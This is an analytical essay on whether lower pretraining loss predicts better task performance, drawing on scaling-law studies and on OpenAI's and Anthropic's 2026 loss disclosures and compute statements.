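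nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up was the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) favours another explanation. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it, capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the increase probably comes from AI systems doing AI research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

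OpenAI's record partly supports nostalgebraist's explanation. Its researchers also had coding agents, but its pace on the index rose only from about 15 points per year before GPT-5's release in August 2025 to between 16 and 17 from then until April 2026. But Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than half a year before its own progress sped up. nostalgebraist's explanation therefore requires that Anthropic greatly expanded its reinforcement learning only later that year.

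## Does a lower pretraining loss bring better performance on tasks?

When two models are trained on the same data, the one with the lower pretraining loss usually performs better on tasks. When the data differ, the model with the lower loss can easily do worse. Even with the same data, a task score may not change until the loss falls below some threshold, and a few methods improve task scores while barely changing the loss. This matters because researchers measure most compute-equivalent gains in loss.

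### From compute to loss to score

Researchers often predict a task score in two stages, first fitting a curve of loss against compute and then one of score against loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani et al., 2025) reports that Meta forecast benchmark scores for Llama 3 this way, but used the loss on the correct answers instead of the loss on general text.

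The second curve is often S-shaped, so equal falls in loss can have very different effects. In an invented example, a recipe's loss follows L = 1.7 + 0.5·(C/10²²)^(−0.15). The task is an exam with four options per question, so guessing gives 25%, and the score depends on the loss as follows:

score = 25 + 75/(1 + e^(20·(L − 2)))

A new recipe then saves a factor of three in compute at every scale.

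| Training compute | Loss, old and new recipe | Score, old and new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 2.41, 2.30 | 25%, 25% |
| 10²² FLOP | 2.20, 2.12 | 26%, 31% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 2.05, 2.00 | 44%, 62% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.95, 1.91 | 80%, 89% |

The new recipe gives a threefold compute saving at both 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOP. At 10²¹, it lowers the loss by 0.11 and the score stays at chance. At 10²³, it lowers the loss by half as much, but the score rises 18 points. Someone who tested the recipe on this exam at 10²¹ FLOP would think it useless. Measuring the loss would show the saving but not its effect on the score.

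Real models show similar thresholds. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that their models scored about 25% on MMLU until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which the score climbed steadily. The threshold was nearly the same for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and for two Chinese tests. On easier tasks, such as answering questions about a given article, scores improved from the start. The 2.2 figure is for one mixture of English and Chinese text, so other recipes will have different thresholds.

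Some researchers had argued that such thresholds come from the scoring, because accuracy doesn't rise when a model gets closer to the right answer without reaching it. Du and colleagues checked this by measuring the probability that each model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually. That probability also began to improve only once the loss had fallen below the threshold.

A model's loss on the correct answer, given only the question, sometimes shows improvement before accuracy does. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *LLMs on the Line*. For Mamba, a design that doesn't use the Transformer's attention mechanism, it fell smoothly on a set of difficult science questions, even though accuracy never rose above chance. But a model can make the right answer more likely and still pick a wrong one, if the wrong one has become more likely too. *Forecasting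 Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that predicting the loss on a task doesn't show whether that loss tracks the performance people care about.

### Models of different sizes with the same loss

The second stage works best if two models with the same loss do equally well on tasks, however they were trained. Du and colleagues tested this by training models of 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They tested copies saved during training on 12 English and Chinese datasets. When they plotted score against loss, the three models' points fell on the same curve. Another 28 models, with between 300 million and 6 billion parameters, gave the same result.

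These models all used the same dataset, tokenizer and architecture, so the experiment applies most directly to changes in the balance between model size and data. The Chinchilla correction is such a change, and its compute saving should therefore hold for task performance as well as loss.

In the same month, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) proposed a formula linking a model's loss to its average error over many tasks. The formula was fitted to small models and used to predict the average error of two larger ones, with 20 times less compute than it took to train the larger models.

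Later work confirmed and extended the finding about equal loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared more than 6,000 saved models and found that the relation between general loss and task loss stayed almost the same when they changed the number or width of the layers. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence. They found that accuracy on several easy tasks depended on loss in the same way whether a Transformer had normalization before or after each block. They conclude that, with the same data, an architecture that needs less compute than another to reach every level of loss also needs less compute to reach any ability.

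If that holds at the frontier, a method that reaches the same loss with less compute also reaches the same abilities with less compute. But the largest models in the comparison had 134 million parameters. Even training the 32-billion-parameter model from 2024 took only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fortieth of GPT-4's compute.

There is also evidence that the pattern could weaken as models approach the lowest possible loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained models on artificial text produced by known rules or by another language model, so that they could calculate this minimum exactly. Near the minimum, larger models did better on tasks than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Models also kept improving on tasks when training continued after the loss had stopped falling. Adding a training objective designed to harm task performance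 produced models with the same loss but worse results.

Liu and colleagues explain this by how sensitive a model's loss is to small changes in its weights. Among models with the same loss, those whose loss hardly changed when their weights were altered slightly did better on tasks than those whose loss rose sharply. The researchers prove that ordinary training, with its random choice of batches, tends to drift towards weights where the loss is less sensitive.

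The experiments used fill-in-the-blank models with at most 730 million parameters, and the researchers say that reaching the loss floor on real text required too much compute. The results show that models with equal loss can differ in ability, but not that today's frontier models are close enough to the floor for this to matter much.

### How many task scores follow a predictable line?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examines each of the 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data separately. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to follow a simple line after a transformation of the loss. On the other 28, some scores fell as loss decreased, some rose and then fell, and others jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear line, or showed no trend.

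Gadre and colleagues had predicted the average over tasks, which can follow a smooth trend even when most of the individual tasks don't. Their models were also small by current standards, with the largest run using about one-fortieth of GPT-3's compute, so many of the harder tasks may have been too difficult for them. In Du and colleagues' experiments, all 28 smaller models scored close to chance on MMLU and GSM8K.

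The experimental setup also affected the pattern. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks that another research team had also used. On a test of common sense, scores moved up and down in one dataset and followed a clean line in the other. The two teams' setups differed in the number of answer choices given to the models, among other things. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one team's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods might make more tasks predictable.

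Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, replied with 130 training runs of models with up to 17 billion parameters. They skipped the middle step and fitted accuracy directly to training compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy after a correction for guessing, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula was fitted to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 1.5 percentage points, compared with more than 4 for the two-stage method. The two-stage curves sometimes matched the runs used for fitting better but extrapolated worse, because errors in the predicted loss carried over into the predicted score.

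This is a good answer to the objection that task scores are unpredictable, but it has limits. The Apple team fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, and found that extrapolation became reliable only above a compute threshold that differed between tasks. The formula can't predict when a flat score will start to rise. Each fit also describes only one training recipe. If a new optimizer lowers the loss by a known amount, someone must train a series of models with it before a formula that goes straight from compute to accuracy can show how much accuracy will improve. A forecaster still needs the second stage to convert a reduction in loss into a gain on tasks.

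Researchers have also tried to predict task performance from more than a single average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging over tokens hides useful detail and that no single type of curve fits every task. It trains a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves.

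### Optimizers

Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that optimizer settings made almost no difference to the relation between losses on different texts. But they varied only the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay, and compared AdamW only with the older optimizer Adam. They left out most of the Adam runs because those runs failed to converge. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about newer optimizers such as Muon.

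*Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on Muon. Compared with AdamW, Muon lowered the pretraining loss by 0.029 and raised the average score on eight benchmarks by 2.3 points, as one would expect if task performance follows loss. The paper's own method, also called Nexus, is a counterexample, because it raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model by 3.2 points while lowering its loss by only 0.004, from 1.606 to 1.602.

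Normal training adds up the gradients from several batches and then adjusts the model once. Nexus makes a temporary copy of the model, adjusts the copy after every batch, and then uses the copy's total change as the gradient for the real model. Since each small adjustment starts where the last one ended, the method favours changes that help with several batches at once, usually from different sources. It aims for a model that suits each source fairly well instead of a compromise that is far from the best setting for any of them. The extra computation is negligible.

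The improvement was uneven. Scores rose from 44% to 59% on GSM8K and from 32% to 40% on a harder set of math problems, but stayed at 38% on one Python programming test and fell from 32.8% to 29.6% on a set of graduate-level science questions. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the average score rose by 1.7 points although the loss was identical. The main experiments used private data from ByteDance, and no one has shown that the effect holds in much larger models.

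Qiu and colleagues' rule for converting loss into compute equates Muon's lower loss in this test to about 1.4 times as much compute, and Nexus's to about 1.05 times. A developer who ranked the two by loss would keep Muon and probably discard Nexus, although Nexus did slightly better on tasks. Chen and colleagues also measured loss on a separate private collection of text, where loss tracks benchmark scores closely. Nexus lowered the loss on that text by 0.012, three times as much as on the pretraining data. Measuring loss on well-chosen text can therefore reveal part of a gain that pretraining loss does not show.

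### Architecture and tokenizer

Mamba and the Transformer-based Llama have very different architectures, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues found nearly the same relationship between general loss and task loss in both. Trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, each reached a loss of 2.90 on that text. Their average loss on five tasks was 3.88 for Mamba and 4.04 for Llama. With two other datasets, the architectures differed by at most 0.03. All the models had about 420 million parameters.

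Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compared them with ordinary dense Transformers, training both on about 65 billion tokens. At equal loss, the two kinds did about equally well on mathematics and common-sense reasoning, but the mixture-of-experts models did better on factual questions.

Two artificial tasks show why. In the first, models memorized a phone book. A mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters remembered more entries than a dense model with ten times as many parameters, because each expert can store different entries. In the second, models had to find the shortest path between two points in a network they hadn't seen before. Adding experts barely helped, because it doesn't increase the computation on each token, and performance depended mainly on the number of active parameters.

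Jelassi and colleagues also prove that a single-layer network of narrow experts can't solve a certain path-finding problem, however many experts it has, while a somewhat wider dense single-layer network can. Real models have dozens of layers and can write out intermediate steps, so the proof doesn't establish the same limit for them.

Compute savings estimated from pretraining loss should therefore be about right for a mixture-of-experts model's reasoning but too low for its recall. Mixture-of-experts models do worse on reasoning than dense models with the same total number of parameters, but those dense models take far more compute to train. That comparison is relevant when memory is limited, but not for measuring savings in training compute.

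Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention one other possible exception, based on earlier research. When developers train a small model and build a deeper one from its layers, the deeper model's task scores relate to its loss in a markedly different way.

Loss per token can't be compared directly between models that use different tokenizers, which split text into tokens. If a tokenizer makes longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. Researchers correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text. After that correction, Mayilvahanan and colleagues saw only minor differences between tokenizers. One group of public models departed from the curve the others followed, possibly because these models use the same weights to read tokens and to predict them, but nobody has tested that explanation.

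### Data

Data has by far the largest effect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained the same 417-million-parameter Llama design on three datasets, including C4, a general collection of cleaned web pages, and The Pile, a mix of web pages, books, code and academic papers (the version used here leaves out copyrighted text). The table shows each model's average loss on five collections of general text and its loss on the correct answers to test questions.

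| Training data | General text, average | HellaSwag (everyday events) | MMLU | Five tasks, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.68 |

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same average loss on general text but very different task losses. The model trained on The Pile had the lowest general loss but did much worse on tasks than the FineWeb-Edu model. A slightly smaller model trained on FineWeb-Edu had an MMLU loss of 3.52, so small changes in a model can change its MMLU loss a lot, and the MMLU figures may exaggerate the gap. Without MMLU, the FineWeb-Edu model still does best on tasks and the Pile model does worst.

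The text used to measure loss can determine which dataset looks more efficient. Lourie and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large public dataset, on a conversational question-answering test. The RedPajama models appeared to do better at a given loss when they measured loss on C4 text, but the C4 models appeared to do better when they measured it on code.

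Some abilities depend on data that a training set may hardly contain. Krajewski and colleagues trained one series of models only on C4. As compute increased, the loss fell and scores on general questions rose predictably, but scores on programming and mathematics stayed at chance up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

### Fine-tuning after longer pretraining

Developers fine-tune almost every model before releasing it, so a lower pretraining loss is useful only if its benefits survive fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025) describes a case in which they didn't. OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, kept improving on tasks as pretraining increased from 2.3 trillion to 3 trillion tokens. But after both versions were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version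 at following them and about 2% worse on science questions. It did no better than a version pretrained on half as much text.

The researchers traced this to models' growing sensitivity to changes in their weights. They trained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time and then added the same amount of random noise to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its loss. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. At first, longer pretraining improves a model more than the added sensitivity harms it, but eventually the harm outweighs the improvement. Smaller adjustments during fine-tuning do less damage, though they also limit how much the model can learn.

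The problem appeared in OLMo-1B at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. It didn't appear in a 7-billion-parameter version trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Microsoft AI usually trains on 500 to 1,000 tokens per parameter, which is between the two, so it is hard to tell whether commercial models are affected. The result matters most for small models built to be cheap to run, which are rarely at the capability frontier.

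Optimizers can also affect fine-tuning, but the evidence conflicts. Li, Gai and colleagues found that models pretrained with AdamW overtook those pretrained with Muon once both had seen enough data. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports instead that Muon's advantage grew with more data in models with 1.2 billion parameters. With the Chinchilla amount of data, models that used Muon for both pretraining and fine-tuning averaged 21% on four benchmarks, compared with 17% for models that used AdamW for both. With eight times as much data, the averages were 31% and 25%. About half of Muon's advantage remained when the fine-tuning used AdamW.

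### Which compute savings carry over to tasks?

| What changes | Do models with equal loss do equally well on tasks? | Known exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of model size and data | Yes, in most tests | Models close to the loss floor; small models after very long pretraining |
| Optimizer | Usually | Nexus, which improves tasks at almost the same loss |
| Architecture | Usually | Mixture-of-experts models, which recall more facts |
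| Tokenizer | Roughly, if loss is per byte | A group of public models, for unknown reasons |
| Data | No | |

The two changes that dominate the MIT team's estimate of past progress, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, belong to the first and third rows. The compute they save at a fixed loss should therefore be a reasonable estimate of the compute they save at fixed task performance, although these studies didn't include LSTMs. In most known cases where an optimizer or architecture departs from the pattern, loss understates the new method's gain on tasks.

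When the training data changes, a compute-equivalent gain measured by loss can overstate or understate the gain on tasks, or even point in the wrong direction. If better data is the main source of progress at the frontier, as it was in Patel and Han's small experiments, forecasts based on loss miss much of that progress.

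## What do OpenAI's and Anthropic's own records show about loss, compute and capability?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's records suggest that better training recipes have recently advanced the capability frontier more than larger training runs have. They also show that much of this progress doesn't appear in pretraining loss. OpenAI published its loss record on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic followed on December 4. Both companies plot loss against time rather than training compute, so outsiders can't calculate a compute-equivalent gain from either curve.

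### OpenAI's case for loss

Pachocki argues that most of the techniques AI developers use only harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, which is training a model to predict a very large body of text. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a program can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make smaller files. A million tokens of code would take up about 164 kilobytes at GPT-4's loss of about 0.91, and about 137 kilobytes at a loss of 0.76.

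虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, lists the loss levels that Pachocki links to new abilities. The middle column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the right token.

| Loss | Probability of the right token | What OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
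| 0.76 | 47% | A run of groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Possibly further transformative abilities |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. When the loss reached about 0.76, the models began solving them one after another. Pachocki thinks something similar could conceivably happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027.

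Loss and these abilities are less closely linked than the table suggests. The models that solved open problems had also been through more reinforcement learning than GPT-4, and OpenAI's figures don't separate the effect of that training from the effect of lower loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore a guess about the loss at which the next surprising capability will appear, and Pachocki doesn't say what that capability will be.

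### Three flat years and a steep fall

OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out that it then barely changed between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 and became very large by GPT-6.2.

METR's two straight lines, with slopes of 0.022 and 0.156 a year, meet in February 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit. According to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR has since given a range for the speed-up instead of a single figure, with loss falling four to ten times faster since early 2026, depending on how one fits the trend.

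The lower end of that range is probably closer to the speed-up at OpenAI's frontier. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had a loss of about 0.876, well below the models released just before and after it. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had about the same loss. OpenAI's lowest loss fell by 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. It then fell by at least 0.067 a year, nearly four times as fast, to reach 0.76 by November 2026. Part of METR's sevenfold figure comes from the higher-loss models that OpenAI released after GPT-4.5.

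Forecasts depend on which trend is used. OpenAI would go from 0.76 to Pachocki's next range in about five or six months at 0.156 a year, but would take about three years at 0.022 a year.

### Why scaling laws would predict a slowdown

When compute grows by a constant factor each year, the standard formula for loss predicts smaller and smaller improvements, because the reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage every year. If the reducible loss starts at 0.5, compute grows fivefold a year and the exponent is 0.05, loss falls by 0.039 in the first year, 0.036 in the second and 0.028 in the fifth.

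A straight line on a graph of loss against time therefore requires effective compute to grow at an increasing rate. If the line suddenly becomes seven times as steep around a given loss, the yearly growth factor in effective compute must rise to about its seventh power. Growth of 1.5-fold a year would have to become about 17-fold, and a yearly doubling would have to become about 128-fold growth.

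The growth implied by OpenAI's curve depends on the loss floor and the exponent for this sample of code, and nobody outside the company knows either. The table below starts from a loss of 0.90 and uses two values for each. The exponents are the Chinchilla value and the lower one used above, and both floors are invented.

| Floor | Exponent | Yearly growth in effective compute for a fall of 0.022 | Yearly growth for a fall of 0.156 |
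|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.154 | 1.2× | 3.4× |
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.6× | 45× |
| 0.4 | 0.154 | 1.3× | 11× |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 2.5× | 1,800× |

In the first row, OpenAI could have produced the entire 2026 drop in loss by increasing training compute at the industry's usual fivefold pace, without improving its recipe. That row is unlikely because it assumes a loss floor of zero, which would make code perfectly predictable. In the last row, better recipes would have to account for nearly all of the drop. The loss curve alone doesn't show which row is closer to the truth. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the missing evidence, which is the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

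In every row of the column for the earlier, slower decline, the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models grew less than fivefold a year, which is slower than the industry's training compute alone. Yet researchers measured large compute savings at fixed performance during this period. If pretraining efficiency improved threefold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it rose about twentyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Assuming a floor of 0.4, a model trained with GPT-4's compute and the improved methods should then have reached a loss between 0.72 and 0.84, but GPT-5.2's loss stayed close to GPT-4's 0.91.

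The most likely explanation is that, until 2026, OpenAI mostly used its better training recipes to make base models that were just as good but smaller and cheaper to run, and used the savings for reinforcement learning. A developer can instead use an efficiency gain to train a stronger base model with a lower loss, but a forecaster who assumes that it will do so can be wrong for years.

### Other readings of the 2026 fall

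The LessWrong user gw suggests that delayed research and computing capacity reached OpenAI's models all at once. On this reading, the steep decline in loss comes from clearing a backlog and will flatten again. Averaged over the whole period since GPT-4, OpenAI's loss fell by at least 0.04 a year, about twice METR's earlier rate and a quarter of the later one. Anthropic's record fits this reading fairly well. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling before then. The flat years were thus specific to OpenAI, not a limit of pretraining. Raschka similarly argues that across the industry, pretraining never stopped improving, but reinforcement learning took most of the attention.

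A change of tokenizer could also have distorted the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and GPT-4o moved to o200k, which has a vocabulary about twice as large. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for this change. A larger vocabulary usually makes tokens longer, which raises the loss per token even when the model is no worse. If o200k split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.86 on the old scale. The curve would then hide a real improvement between 2023 and 2024 and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. But this switch came too early to produce the fall in 2026, so a tokenizer change could explain that fall only if OpenAI had switched again, to a tokenizer with shorter tokens.

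Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes on AI scaling, worries that the curve's whole shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and adds that OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small. A small sample makes each figure less precise, but it casts less doubt on the differences between models, because they were all tested on the same code and chance quirks in the sample would affect them all in much the same way.

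The choice of text may be a bigger problem than the sample size, because OpenAI measured loss only on code from its own codebase. A developer that adds more code to its training data will lower that loss even if the model gets no better at predicting anything else, and Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the things that companies still have to work out. OpenAI would have had good reason to add code, since its customers use the models heavily for programming. Some of the fall in loss could therefore reflect a shift in what the models are good at, though their better performance on open mathematical problems suggests that such a shift doesn't explain all of it.

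Some evidence suggests that better training recipes contributed to the fall. 虎嗅网 reports that researchers working on the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra credited a key insight to discussions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Another researcher said an algorithm worked only after Codex suggested a change. These anecdotes show that OpenAI changed its pretraining algorithms, but not how much of the fall came from those changes rather than from compute.

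### GPT-4o and o3

Kaplan responded to OpenAI with Anthropic's loss curve and examples of models whose losses are nearly equal but whose abilities differ greatly, most clearly GPT-4o and o3. In the table, the losses and the scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, come from oaoage's summary of Kaplan's post. The last column gives Epoch AI's scores for the same models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Epoch Capabilities Index |
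|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

o3's loss is 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, while its AECI score is 22 points higher. On Epoch AI's index the gap is 18 points, and the two models' margins of error don't overlap. Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete in METR's tests. By that rule, o3 could complete tasks about 13 times as long as GPT-4o could.

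Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, which greatly increased capability while hardly changing loss. Longer answers also contributed, since o3, unlike GPT-4o, reasons at length before it replies. Pretraining loss doesn't capture this because it measures how well a model predicts each token of an existing text, without first writing out any reasoning. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki also acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity.

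This example is awkward for anyone measuring efficiency gains, because the step from GPT-4o to o3 barely improved loss but was one of the largest advances OpenAI had made on benchmarks, and it moved the frontier.

GPT-4.5 shows that loss still matters when post-training is more alike. Like GPT-4o, it answers without long reasoning, but its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score was about 9 or 10 points higher. It came out nine months later, so better post-training may explain part of that lead.

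Kaplan's other two objections are to using loss as a safety limit. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replies that a company could change its measured loss by arranging training differently or reformatting the test, and that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. The first objection also applies to research. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so a reader can't compare the two levels, and even comparing the slopes assumes that loss on both samples responds to progress in a similar way.

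### Why the capability indexes didn't speed up

If lower loss makes models more capable, the sharp fall in loss in 2026 should have shown up in their scores. METR found no matching change in the trend of either the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or its own METR Capability Index. The expected jump is hard to calculate, but it is not small. For every 0.01 that loss fell, the ECI rose by about 0.9 points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by about 3.2 points from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. At those rates, a fall of 0.156 a year would add between 14 and 49 points a year to the roughly 16 that OpenAI's models had already been gaining while their loss was nearly flat.

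Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered an explanation on December 5, 2026. Techkoll reports that they think models also differ in how well they use the extra output tokens they generate when reasoning at length. Better use of those tokens can raise benchmark scores even when the base model's loss hardly changes. The balance between this skill and pretraining has varied over time among OpenAI's models. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so they measure the combined effect of the two. The researchers presented this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

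On this account, OpenAI's models improved in 2024 and 2025 mainly by learning to reason at length, and in 2026 more of the improvement came from pretraining. The index could rise steadily throughout, but only if gains from reasoning slowed at about the time gains from pretraining sped up. That timing looks like a coincidence unless OpenAI moved researchers and compute from reasoning to pretraining.

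If the hypothesis is right, the scores of models that answer without writing out their reasoning should have started rising faster in early 2026. A study that OpenAI published on November 10 offers some support. According to 虎嗅网, it found that models became steadily better at complex reasoning without a written chain of thought as their pretraining loss fell. But the finding relates ability to loss, not to time, so it doesn't establish when the ability began to improve faster.

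The indexes may also miss some progress because, as Epoch AI notes, benchmarks with scores near 0% or 100% barely distinguish between models. Most benchmarks don't test the abilities that Pachocki associates with losses below 0.8, such as solving open mathematical problems. Those abilities could accelerate while a composite of older tests stayed almost unchanged. In that case the loss curve would be a better indicator than the indexes for 2026, even though it was worse for 2024.

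### Anthropic's loss and compute

Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released, so loss and capability improved together in this case.

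Anthropic's disclosures about compute bear more directly on whether better recipes extend the frontier. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some of those models advanced the frontier. He added that many took far less, and that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the same 10²⁶ figure to Kaplan.

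If training compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a frontier model in March 2026 would have taken about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Some of Anthropic's frontier models took less than a twenty-fifth of that, and less than five times as much as GPT-4.

By a rough calculation, extra training compute can explain only a small part of the Claude models' lead over GPT-4. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on Epoch AI's index, with 154.0. A Claude model that moved the frontier on this index in 2026 must have scored higher, which puts it at least 28 points above the original GPT-4. The differences between Meta's three Llama 3.1 models suggest that five times more training compute adds 3 to 8 points. The other 20 or more points would come from better data, architecture and post-training, and from longer reasoning when the model answers.

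This is the most direct evidence that recipes extend the frontier, because it concerns models that set records and comes from people who know how much compute those models used. Most other estimates rely on outsiders' guesses about compute and cover models that were catching up. This evidence conflicts with the 80–90% share that Mertens and colleagues attributed to compute, though inflated estimates of training compute may explain part of the disagreement.

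Anthropic has shown that its newer recipes produce much better models with modest amounts of compute, but this doesn't show that savings measured at fixed performance predict the capability frontier. Testing that would also require an earlier measurement of how much compute those recipes saved in reaching an old result, and a comparison of the forecast based on it with what happened.

### What the 10²⁶ figure leaves out

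According to 机器之心, the figure covers a single training run. Developers also use compute for experiments, failed runs and generating training data with other models. Suppose a company uses 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, nine-tenths of it on experiments, and trains its best model with the remaining 10²⁶. If the company's total compute triples the following year and the final run stays the same size, someone who looks only at the final run will attribute the whole improvement to better algorithms. But the company may have found those algorithms only because it could run three times as many experiments, or larger ones.

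Kaplan doesn't deny this, and in the same post he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic's growing supply of compute goes mainly into discovering better recipes rather than into larger final runs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes the allocation of compute among three things the public should be able to track, along with how much AI research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents.

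Stronger internal models could also make the figure misleading. If Anthropic trained a released model partly on the outputs of a larger, unreleased one, the released model could set a public record with little compute of its own, and the rise in the public frontier would partly reflect the larger model's compute. The word "most" does not rule out such a larger model, and the three internal models show that Anthropic does not always release its best systems. Anthropic's statements contain no evidence that it distilled its record-setting models in this way.

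The calculation with GPT-4 also has weak points. OpenAI trained GPT-4 and Anthropic trained the Claude models, so the gap includes any difference in skill between the two companies in 2023. It also reflects compute used to answer questions, which counts of training FLOP exclude. Several of a reasoning model's 28 points may come from the thousands of tokens it writes before each answer.

Anthropic and OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty without revealing their training recipes. Each could publish the loss and training compute of its models, and the total compute it used for research in the same period.

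## Did better software raise the peak strength of chess and Go programs?

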